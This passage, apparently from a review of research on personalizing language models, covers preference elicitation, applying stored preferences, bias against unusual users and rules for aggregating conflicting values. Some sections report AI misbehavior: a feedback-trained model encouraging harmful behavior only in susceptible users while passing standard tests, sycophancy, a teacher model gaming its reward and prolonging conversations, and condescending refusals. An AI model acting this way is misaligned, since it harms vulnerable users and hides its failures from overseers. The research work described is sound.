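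A separate language model estimates these probabilities from the conversation so far. In the main experiment, a model taught two types of simulated students, those who learn best from hands-on activities and those who prefer to listen to lectures or stories. If a question raises the estimated probability of the student's true type from 0.5 to 0.9, the teacher receives a reward of 0.4. If the next turn reveals nothing more, the reward for that turn is 0.

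The table shows how often three versions of the reward beat ordinary multi-turn RLHF, with Gemini 1.5 Pro comparing the conversations:

| What the reward measures | Better personalized | Better conversation overall |
|---|---|---|
| Change in probability | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Change in the logarithm of the probability | 74% | 57.5% |
| Probability itself, minus one half | 63% | 40.5% |

All three versions made the teaching more personal, but only the logarithmic one also improved the conversation as a whole. The version in the last row also rewarded the teacher again on every turn for knowledge it already had, so the teacher learned to prolong conversations.

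Another variant rewarded the teacher when the estimates became more certain, whether or not they were correct. That teacher did well with hands-on students and badly with the others. In one conversation, it insisted on hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories. Wan and colleagues think it had learned to make students look like one type instead of finding out their type. Avoiding this requires a reward based on the student's true type, which is available in a simulation but usually not for real users. Two clearly defined types are also much easier to tell apart than the tastes of real people.

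### When a known preference doesn't apply

Asking doesn't help when the assistant already knows the preference but uses it at the wrong time. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *PairPref* with 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same request and the same stored preference, which remains true of the user. Only the circumstances differ, so that the preference should guide the answer in one situation but not the other.

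In one pair of situations, a user who wants food hot enough to numb the mouth asks, "What should I order?" In the first, the user is at a noodle place, ordering dinner only for themselves. In the second, the user is sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The user's taste is the same in both, but a bowl with extra chilies suits only the first.

The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71.0 to 92.0 percent of pairs and handled both situations properly in only 3.6 to 18.3 percent. These figures exclude pairs in which an answer offered alternatives without committing to one.

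The models did better when choosing among four prepared replies, getting both situations right in 24 to 66 percent of pairs. But a model that chose correctly often failed to write a suitable answer for the same pair. For example, one user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and is at a market counter with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply that recommended plain drip coffee, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and walk to another shop.

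A stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true without being applicable, helped GPT-6 Astra. The share of pairs in which the model used the preference in both situations fell from 71 to 54 percent, and its success rate rose from 17.9 to 26.8 percent. The prompt did little to help the other four models tested with it, and two of them used the preference in both situations slightly more often.

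The scoring may make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. A reply that suggests a mild bowl with chili oil on the side would serve both diners, but the judge, a language model, could count it as using the preference and mark the pair as a failure. Nobody checked the judge's verdicts on the written answers against human ones. Two people reviewed the situations in 200 pairs after the researchers had revised more than half of those pairs, and both still thought that 16 pairs had the two situations reversed. Errors on that scale couldn't explain success rates below 20 percent.

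### When a preference may have changed

The noodle lover's taste was clear, but in other cases the assistant can't be sure that an old preference still holds. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three states. A preference is established if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, uncertain if the evidence is ambiguous, and revised if newer evidence has replaced it. In the paper's example, a user first tells the assistant that she likes savory dishes best. Her later remark about trying bakeries in her area puts that in doubt, and in the end she reports that sweet things have grown on her.

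The researchers showed people 500 conversations in five languages and asked which of several replies they preferred. The table shows how often people chose each strategy:

| What the assistant does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the stored preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
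| Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Changes course to fit the new evidence | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

People agreed strongly about established preferences. For uncertain ones, they split almost evenly between the two kinds of question and a general answer with several options. Even after a revision, only about a quarter chose the reply that simply switched to the new preference, and nearly half chose one that asked or checked first.

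Dey and colleagues counted one of the five strategies as acceptable for established preferences, three for uncertain ones and four for revised ones, based on which strategies people favored in each case. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, used an acceptable strategy 83.1 percent of the time for established preferences, 36.9 percent for uncertain ones and 47.9 percent for revised ones. Choosing at random would have scored 60 percent on uncertain preferences and 80 percent on revised ones. The models scored lower because they mostly acted on the old preference, which was their main strategy in 59 percent of answers about uncertain preferences and 52 percent about revised ones.

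As in PairPref, the models were much better at recognizing a good reply than at writing one. They picked an acceptable reply from four options more than 80 percent of the time in every state. When told which strategy to use, the models carried it out in 95 percent of cases, so their difficulty was choosing a strategy unaided. Prompts didn't solve this. Worked examples raised scores on revised preferences by 4.7 points but lowered scores on established ones by 3.4, because the models became more cautious everywhere.

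To find out why, Dey and colleagues examined the internal activations of four smaller open models. A simple classifier could identify the state of the preference from these activations about 80 percent of the time, but strengthening or removing that signal hardly affected which strategy the model used. The models seemed to represent that a preference was in doubt without using that information. They therefore added a training reward for when the strategy represented inside the model matched the mix of strategies people had chosen for that state. Across the three states, the four models' average score was 48.0 percent before training, 55.5 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning and 65.5 percent with the extra reward.

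## Which users does personalization serve worse?

The users served worse are mainly those with unusual preferences. A system with limited evidence about someone relies partly on its population prior, which misleads it about people who aren't typical. It relies on the prior even more if the user has little history or writes in a way the system interprets poorly. A model may also give people worse answers because of the group they seem to belong to, although estimates of this effect vary widely and some are close to zero.

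### Why unusual users lose

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that people's dislike of spicy food has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in the population. The Mumbai traveler's true value is 2, a stronger dislike than about 98 percent of people have if the values follow a normal distribution. The system doesn't know this value. It has only the traveler's choices and remarks, each of which equals the true value plus random noise with a variance of 4. The estimate with the smallest average squared error across the population is

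estimate = n / (n + 4) × average of the user's n observations

The fraction is the weight on the user's own data, and the remaining weight goes to the population average, which is 0.

| Observations | Weight on the user's data | Expected estimate if the true value is 2 | Expected estimate if the true value is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 16 | 80% | 1.6 | 0 |
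| 64 | 94% | 1.9 | 0 |

After 4 observations, the system's expected estimate for the traveler is only halfway between the average person's value and the traveler's true value. After 16, the expected estimate is 1.6. For a user at the average, the estimate has no such bias at any stage.

Developers still have a good reason to use this formula, because it lowers the average error. With 4 observations, the plain average of a user's own data has an expected squared error of 1 for every user. The formula lowers that to 0.5 on average across the population and to 0.25 for a user at the population average, but raises it to 1.25 for the traveler. About 8 percent of people, those whose true value is more than 1.73 from the population average, are worse off, and a developer who checked only the average error would miss this.

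By the same calculation, a shorter history can make the estimate more biased. If two people share the traveler's taste, but one has given the system 16 observations and the other only 1, their expected estimates are 1.6 and 0.4. The estimate for an occasional user with average tastes does not have this bias.

When a system reads someone's language or style poorly, the errors act like extra noise. If the noise variance for a user is 16 instead of 4, the expected estimate after 4 observations falls from 1.0 to 0.4, and the system needs 16 observations to reach 1.0. These figures assume the system knows how unreliable its reading is. If it doesn't, it will still give the user's data a weight of 50 percent, and its estimates will vary twice as much from one such user to the next. More data eventually corrects random misreading, but not consistent misreading, such as taking a polite, indirect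 refusal for agreement every time.

A system can also start from a group's average instead of the whole population's. If it places the traveler in a group of people who love spice, with an average of −1 and the same spread of tastes, the expected estimate after 4 observations is 0.5 instead of 1.0. Starting from group averages helps people who resemble their group and hurts people who don't, which is consistent with the fall in accuracy on preferences that defy stereotypes.

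### Eight methods on three datasets

Real methods are more complicated than this formula, but one comparison shows the same trade-off. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, tested eight methods, including two reward models that don't personalize at all. Most of the methods used the small, old Llama 2 7B. The three datasets differ in how much their users disagree:

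- P-SOUPS has simulated users with opposite wishes about expertise, detail and style. Nearly every comparison divides them sharply.
- The Reddit summaries come from five real annotators, each of whom agreed with the majority on 81 to 87 percent of comparisons.
- PersonalLLM uses eight existing reward models as its users. One of them, User 8, agreed with the majority only 33 percent of the time.

The paper reports that methods differed by up to 36 percent when users strongly disagreed. This matches the 36-point gap in accuracy on P-SOUPS between the best method, Personalized RM, which predicted 86 percent of choices, and a model that received a user ID with each prompt, which predicted 50 percent. A model trained on everyone's pooled choices scored 49 percent, about as well as guessing, because the users' preferences largely cancel out. On the Reddit summaries, where people mostly agreed,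 Personalized RM scored only 4 points higher than the pooled model, at 68 percent versus 64 percent.

The results for individual users on PersonalLLM are more revealing than the averages:

| Method | User 8 | Range for the other seven | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, pooled choices | 35% | 58–86% | 72% |
| Variational preference learning (VPL) | 35% | 58–86% | 72% |
| One model with user IDs | 36% | 69–85% | 73% |
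| Personalized RM | 57% | 83–95% | 84% |
| Separate model for each user | 71% | 73–89% | 81% |
| Group preference optimization | 81% | 46–84% | 72% |

Personalized RM had the highest average accuracy but served User 8 far worse than any other user. It learns to predict both each user's choices and those of a generic user. Compared with separate models, this raised accuracy for six of the eight users, by as much as 15 points, but lowered User 8's by 14. As in the spice example, using other people's data hurt the user who was least like them.

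VPL had exactly the same accuracy as the pooled model for every user, probably because it had learned to ignore its description of the user.

However, personalization doesn't always serve unusual users worst. Group preference optimization learns from many people how to predict preferences from a few examples. It did best for User 8 but did worse than guessing for two users whose tastes were closer to the majority's. A developer would have to check each user's results to find out whom a given method serves poorly.

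Separate models protect unusual users but need a lot of data. On PersonalLLM, their average accuracy rose from 74 percent with 1,000 training examples to 86 percent with 100,000. For new users with only 30 comparisons each, group preference optimization reached 83 percent, compared with 74 percent for the pooled model. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73 percent, no better than the pooled model. These figures are averages, and accuracy might be much lower for a new user with User 8's tastes.

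### What the safety figure measures

Dong and colleagues also report that personalization can introduce up to 20 percent safety misalignment. To measure this, they started with a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, trained it further on each dataset, and tested it on RewardBench. This benchmark checks how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The table shows accuracy on its safety section:

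| Reward model | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Pooled choices | 83% | 87% | 70% |
| One model with user IDs | 83% | 93% | 70% |
| Separate model for each user | 88% | 93% | 82% |

The largest drop, 22 points on P-SOUPS, is close to the reported figure. But the pooled model, which doesn't personalize, had an equally large drop, and separate models dropped only 10 points. So the drop seems to come largely from further training on these preferences, whether or not that training distinguishes between users. The test also covers only reward models, so it doesn't show that a personalized chatbot would give 20 percent more unsafe answers, or which users would receive them.

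### Whose ratings shape the default

A population prior depends on whose feedback went into it. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, a paper for the AI conference AAAI. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They used a model without safety filtering so that some answers would be objectionable.

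Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the rating scale.

The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized models with DPO, using equal amounts of feedback from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the results:

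- Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings.
- Models trained on White participants' ratings also scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ratings.
- Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

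Changing the raters therefore changed the models, but only on the quality the raters had judged. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings made no significant difference to the models' emotional awareness. The researchers didn't train separate models on American and German feedback, so the results don't show how a rater's country affects a model.

Conservatives and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet models trained on their feedback scored lower on it. One possible reason is that generous ratings leave less to correct in training. The scores also reflect GPT-4o-mini's judgments, which agreed with those of human experts 85 percent of the time, but conservative or Black users might judge the same models differently. A better test of which users are served worse would have members of each group rate all the models.

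Training a separate model for each group would still serve many people badly. Agreement about toxicity among people in the same group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on women's average judgment, for example, could suit many women poorly.

How developers handled disagreement among raters affected toxicity more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, compared with 0.158 for keeping only the majority's view of each answer. The extra training examples from keeping every rating can't fully explain the difference, because averaging the ratings for each answer worked almost as well, at 0.229.

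### Do some groups get worse answers?

Researchers have repeatedly found differences in what models tell different kinds of users. They mostly infer harm to real people from these differences, because the experiments use invented profiles or attach people's old conversations to questions those people never asked.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and the Claude Opus of the time all did significantly worse on the misconception questions when the biography described someone with little education or someone who wasn't a native English speaker. Claude refused to answer almost 11 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography. The researchers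 judged many of these refusals condescending or mocking.

In the same study, however, GPT-4's accuracy on the science questions didn't fall significantly for less educated users. Neither GPT-4 nor Llama 3 refused less educated foreign users more often, and among highly educated users, country made essentially no difference to either model's accuracy. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies, most of them written by a language model, may be caricatures that exaggerate the effect.

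A result from one kind of demographic cue may not apply to another. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or ethnicity to seven models, including names, direct statements and past conversations. Direct statements produced stronger bias than subtler cues. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that changing the cue could even reverse the direction of a gap between groups.

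Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took about 8,000 real conversations from PRISM and added a question to the end of each, such as whether to see a doctor or what salary to ask for. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered differently depending on the user's ethnicity, gender and age. In some subject areas, the differences between Black and White users or between women and men were statistically significant on more than half of the questions. The models also recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White ones.

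In a study of thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, therefore repeated much of Kearney and colleagues' experiment with three newer or smaller models and measured the size of the gaps. They also recorded the models' actual answers, whereas the earlier study had measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which can shift without changing the answer.

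| Kind of advice | Gap between the most different groups, where significant | Largest differences between individual conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended salary | $342 on average, $883 at most | Up to $20,000 |
| Medical, legal, political and benefits questions | 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, 4.9 at most | Up to 50 points |

Even the largest gap on yes-or-no questions was about two answers in 50. Gaps by education and English proficiency were among the smallest, unlike in the 2024 results with biographies. The models also had trouble inferring users' characteristics. When Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, guessed seven characteristics from each conversation, it did better than always naming the most common group for only two, gender and English proficiency.

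The topic of the earlier conversation mattered more than the user's group. Talking about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and talking about a tight budget or a job search lowered it. Younger people discuss job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower recommendations. So a model can disadvantage a group without identifying any of its members. Telling the model to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with political questions.

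These small gaps are good news, but they don't rule out larger ones elsewhere. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested one-word answers and salary figures, not long explanations, and their conversations came from paid participants writing in English.

### When a profile is in memory

An assistant with memory may have a direct description of its user, which makes the studies with explicit profiles more relevant. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models profiles of advantaged or disadvantaged users, then asked them what people in unrelated situations were likely to feel. The researchers had removed questions whose answers might reasonably depend on the user's background, so the profile shouldn't have mattered. The table shows accuracy for five of the models:

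| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.7% | 69.0% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Six models, all among the stronger ones, did significantly better with advantaged profiles, by 1.3 to 5.2 points. Qwen2.5 7B did better with disadvantaged ones, and the other eight showed no significant gap. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged profiles was much smaller than the drop in performance from having any profile at all.

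Fang and colleagues measured lower accuracy on a multiple-choice test. They did not measure whether a poor user in distress would get worse support, but a second test on emotional advice gives some reason for concern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose worse advice for women and nonbinary users than for men, while a small Qwen3 model did the opposite. These models are all old now, so the pattern may have changed.

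Training can reduce the effect. Two very small models were trained on 500 examples to recognize when a profile is irrelevant. In one, a 5.5-point advantage for privileged users became a 2.3-point disadvantage, and in the other, the gap shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4. Both models became somewhat worse at following instructions.

### Language and writing style

How people write can affect the answer they get even if the model infers nothing about who they are. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a language model to translate real Chinese writing requests into English at different levels of fluency, then compared answers from 34 open models. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but requests with weak organization or limited vocabulary tended to get answers with similar weaknesses.

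Making a request one point more fluent on one of several four-point scales improved the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, while using a model ten times as large improved it by about 0.21 points. A user who writes poorly in several respects could therefore lose about as much answer quality as they would by switching to a much smaller model.

Some of this gap may come from missing information rather than poor English. One of the scales measures how fully a request develops its ideas, so low-scoring requests could be vague. In pairs of requests matched for meaning, better spelling and vocabulary still improved the answers, but better grammar was associated with slightly worse ones. The study covered only the model's first reply. A user could ask for improvements, but that would take more time and effort.

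Users who write in their own language avoid the problem of fluency, but models may not understand every language equally well. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) found that GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 understood some languages better than others. People outperformed the models in nearly every comparison, although GPT-4o matched them in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four newer models on 433 engineering questions in English and Persian and found no significant difference between the two languages. The largest gap was 2.5 points, for Grok 4. But exam questions are carefully worded, so this doesn't show how well the models would understand a casual message in Persian.

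*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found that two models gave users of different identities equal access to answers, as measured by refusals, but that the tone of the answers, including politeness and hedging, varied with the user's identity. These differences might affect whether someone trusts or acts on the advice, but measuring tone doesn't establish that they do.

### Harmful behavior toward a susceptible few

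Personalization can also serve people worse when a system learns too well what earns their approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training small models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one experiment, simulated users discussed personal problems, such as the temptation to use drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement of harmful behavior. Each conversation included background about the user's character.

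Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, Llama 3 8B learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Nobody had told it to treat the two groups differently, but treating them alike would have earned lower ratings from one group, so training favored a model that could tell them apart. Paid annotators are harder to target this way because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

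Such behavior is easy to miss in averages. If a model gives harmful answers to 2 percent of users and good ones to the rest, a random sample of 100 users would include about two affected users. In the 2 percent experiment, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Extra safety training and filtering the training data helped in some settings, but neither reliably solved the problem.

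The experiment shows that training can produce targeted harm, but it doesn't show that deployed systems cause it. Williams and colleagues used no real users, and a language model supplied the ratings. The later GPT-4o update involved real users' ratings, but its flattery wasn't confined to a small susceptible group. It is therefore better evidence for the general concern about user ratings than for the finding about targeting.

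## How should one system be trained when its users' values conflict?

No training rule is best on every measure, so developers have to decide how much benefit to most users they would give up to protect the users who do worst. They face this choice whenever one policy must serve everyone, usually because the system can't tell which type of user it is serving. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out that a single policy may also be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual tastes.

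Suppose that 80 percent of users are type A and 20 percent are type B, and that developers can choose among three policies:

| Policy | Utility for type A | Utility for type B | Average | Worst-off group | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Q | 8 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

A group's regret is the gap between what it gets and the most that any available policy would give it. Under Q, type A gets 2 less than under P, and type B gets 1 less than under R, so Q's worst-case regret is 2. P has the highest average, R is best for the worst-off group, and Q has the smallest worst-case regret. All three are Pareto-optimal, which means that no alternative is better for one group without being worse for the other.

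### Average reward

The average rule multiplies each group's utility by its share of users and adds the results, so everyone counts equally. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi in defense of the rule. The obvious objection is that the rule allows policy P, which leaves a fifth of users with nothing.

The rule doesn't always favor the majority. For example, the college chatbot would show the Pell Grant information, which most students would rather not see, because it is worth so much to the students who need it.

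Shirali and colleagues defend the average because people's choices reveal only differences in utility. Adding 10 to all of type B's utilities would leave every choice unchanged. Each policy's average would rise by 2, so P would stay ahead. But the worst-off group would now get 10 under P, 8 under Q and 4 under R, so a rule based only on the worst-off group would switch from R to P. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, plus a constant, avoids this problem. The proof covers rules that score an answer using only the groups' rewards for that answer. It doesn't cover regret, which also uses the reward from each group's best option, so the added 10 cancels out.

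Training for average utility is difficult because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues showed, anonymous comparisons don't reveal it. Shirali and colleagues extend the proof to any continuous model of choice. Suppose we multiply a population's utilities by 100 and make it 1 percent of a larger population in which everyone else is indifferent. The average utilities stay the same, but at least 99 percent of the comparisons are now random. With larger multiples and proportionally smaller shares, the data can get arbitrarily close to pure noise, whatever the original population wanted.

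Two judgments from the same labeler make an approximate correction possible. Ordinary DPO predicts choices as if everyone had the average difference in reward between two answers, d. The corrected version also uses V, the variance of that difference across users:

P(a preferred to b) ≈ σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) × V

Here σ is the logistic function and σ″ is its second derivative. In a small synthetic test with three equally common types of user, DPO favored answers in the middle, while the corrected version favored the answers with the highest average reward. However, the approximation can be poor when a minority differs sharply from the other users. For example, if the utilities in the table are Bradley-Terry scores, P wins 71 percent of comparisons with Q, but the uncorrected formula gives 73 percent and the corrected one gives 55 percent.

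Developers can recover the average exactly if one member of every user type judges every pair, using only the unanimous verdicts. To represent the example with equally common types, imagine a panel of four type A users and one type B user comparing P with Q. Each type A user prefers P by 2 and the type B user prefers Q by 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

P(all choose P) / P(all choose Q) = e^(2 + 2 + 2 + 2 − 3) = e⁵

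Dividing the exponent by five, the number of panel members, gives 1, which is exactly P's lead in average utility. But the panel would agree only about 2.9 percent of the time, so developers would discard 97 percent of the judgments they had paid for.

This waste is unavoidable for methods like DPO that train the policy directly. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three user types, any loss of this kind that reaches the best policy given unlimited data must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. Developers can avoid discarding these comparisons by training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and using the averages to relabel the data for DPO. That requires knowing the types, as well as extra training and storage.

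For a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on chatbot answers relabeled by three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The standard reward model agreed with the true average preference on 89.6 percent of test pairs, while one trained on unanimous verdicts agreed on 93.9 percent. Using unanimous verdicts also raised agreement from 67.4 to 71.7 percent for policies trained directly. But the researchers resampled the simulated users' choices for each pair until all three types agreed, so they didn't have to discard any pairs. Doing the same with real people would require them to judge the same pair repeatedly.

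Aouad and colleagues need no information about labelers because they assume that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Under that assumption, the answer most people prefer also has the higher average utility, so they try to match the winner of each comparison and ignore the margin. On simulated users modeled on real people, their method disagreed with the population's true preferences 8 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for standard RLHF. But the assumption fails when users split 80-20 into two firm camps, and the method would still leave out the Pell Grant information.

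### The worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a policy to make the lowest group reward as high as possible. The method has four steps:

1. Sort labelers into groups by their choices, and fit a reward model to each group.
2. Find the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy.
3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.
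4. Repeat the second and third steps.

Starting from P, this rule would push the policy toward Q and then R, because type B is the worse-off group under both P and Q. The case for the rule is that it guarantees every group the highest possible minimum, but it can impose large losses on other users. In a population of 100 users, moving from Q to R gives 20 people 1 unit each and takes 4 units from each of the other 80.

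In an experiment with GPT-2, 80 percent of simulated users wanted positive movie reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. One review can satisfy both groups, so the experiment doesn't test how much the majority would have to give up if their wishes conflicted with the minority's.

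A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, another older model, and three pairs of groups played by GPT-4. The table shows how often answers from the trained model beat those of the original model, first for the majority's preferences and then for the minority's:

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10-to-1 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
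| Second | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The minority did 10 to 15 points better under MaxMin-RLHF than under a single reward model trained on the 10-to-1 split. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning their two reward models from a balanced set of users, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. In that comparison, the second group gained 2 to 8 points and the first gained slightly. With only 50 test prompts, chance could explain the smaller differences. *MPO* (2025) also objects that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models is expensive.

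Developers don't have to choose between the average and the minimum. A family of rules in between scores a policy by

W = (Σ share × utility^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the sum runs over groups. Setting ρ to 1 gives the average, and lower values give more weight to whoever has least. In the example, P wins at 1, Q wins at −1 and is still ahead at −5, and R wins at −6. *Projection Optimization* (2025) shows that the MaxMin-RLHF objective is the limit of such a family as the exponent falls toward minus infinity. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) adds separate weights for groups that developers want to prioritize, but proves that these weights stop mattering once the exponent is low enough.

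### Worst-case regret

Chidambaram and colleagues also propose a way to combine EM-DPO's group-specific models into one policy. Their rule minimizes the largest regret of any group, where the regret of group k under policy π is

R(k, π) = group k's reward under its own best policy − group k's reward under π

The method starts with equal weights on all groups. After a few batches of weighted DPO, it measures each group's regret and resets the weights in proportion to e^(η × regret), where η sets how fast the weights change. If the current policy is P, type B's regret is 4 and the other group's is 0. With η at 0.5, type B's weight rises from 50 to 88 percent, and the next batches move the policy toward type B's preferences. The method needs no separate reward models because it calculates rewards from the group-specific language models' probabilities.

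Regret is appealing because it accounts for what each group can get. Type B can never get more than 4, so the rule doesn't take 4 units from type A to raise type B from 3 to 4.

However, the choice can depend on a policy that nobody adopts. Suppose developers discover a fourth policy, worth 0 to type A, who make up 80 percent of users, and 10 to type B. Type B's regret is now 10 under P, 7 under Q and 6 under R, while the new policy gives type A a regret of 10. The smallest worst-case regret is 6, so the rule switches from Q to R for all users.

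Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method on the polling data from four countries and the personality phrases they had used for EM-DPO. These are the largest regrets of any group:

| Policy | Polling data | Personality phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| One DPO model for everyone | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mix of the group models | 3.54 | 6.26 |

On the polling data, the method nearly halved DPO's largest regret without making any group worse off. On the personality phrases, it cut the largest regret by 17 percent but raised another group's regret from 1.46 to 1.74. The researchers also describe a version that is easier to solve because it only combines the group-specific models. If this version simply mixed those models' answers in the example, it could give only P or R, and its best mix would have a largest regret of 2.4, which is worse than Q's.

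### Pareto-optimal policies

A weaker requirement is to rule out policies that are needlessly bad for someone. A policy worth 7 to type A and 2 to type B would fail, because Q is better for both. Almost anyone can accept this requirement, and it doesn't involve comparing one group's gain with another's loss. But P, Q and R all meet it, so developers can't use it to choose among them.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, therefore aim for a varied set of models. Their method, POPL, needs neither group labels nor the number of groups. It starts with many random candidates and goes through the recorded comparisons one at a time in random order. At each comparison it keeps only the candidates that rank the two answers as the user did, or all the remaining candidates if none do. If the first comparison comes from a type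 A user who prefers P's answer to Q's, the candidate for P survives and those for Q and R drop out. If it comes from a type B user who prefers Q's answer to P's, the candidate for P drops out and later comparisons decide between Q and R. POPL repeats this with new random orders to fill a pool of survivors, then makes small random changes to them and starts again.

Each group's best policy is provably Pareto-optimal with respect to everyone's comparisons, as long as the choices contain no noise. But real choices are noisy, and a careless click can eliminate a good candidate.

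POPL was tested on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data that Siththaranjan and colleagues had used. Averaged across the set, its reward models scored the harmful answer higher in 17.6 percent of test pairs, compared with 25.1 percent for a standard reward model. They agreed with human judgments of helpfulness 66.1 percent of the time, compared with 68.2 percent for the standard model. Ranking answers by the 10th percentile of the set's scores lowered the harmful rate to 15.0 percent, slightly worse than the best risk-averse version of distributional preference learning. In a simple navigation game where one group of simulated users preferred the top door and the other the bottom door, POPL found a policy for each group, while the rival method found a policy for only one group.

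Someone still has to choose from the set of policies. *LEMUR* (2026), a later method for learning from teachers who disagree, finds the possible trade-offs but explicitly treats which one is fair as a separate normative question. Halpern and colleagues list several ways to use such a set, including showing users several answers, writing a consensus statement, and sampling from the policies at random. Each still requires a choice about whose values count and how much.

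None of these four sets of experiments compares the rules on the same users. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) comes closer, comparing the minimum, average and maximum of groups' rewards with an adaptive rule. In one setting, using the minimum produced the most even results, with a fairness index of about 0.99, but the worst-served group scored 0.28. Under the adaptive rule, the index was 0.97 and the worst-served group scored 0.31. Training on the minimum reward therefore doesn't guarantee the highest minimum in practice. Evenness is also a poor measure of how well the worst-served group does, because results are equally even whether every group scores 2 or every group scores 4.

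### How groups and scales change the choice

The average rule depends on how many people belong to each type, but not on where developers draw the lines between groups. If type B made up half of the labelers instead of a fifth, Q would have the highest average in the training data, at 5.5. The other two rules ignore the groups' sizes but depend heavily on the lines. Suppose type B actually consists of two equal halves with different tastes:

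| Group | Share of users | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 80% | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| First half of type B | 10% | 0 | 1 | 8 |
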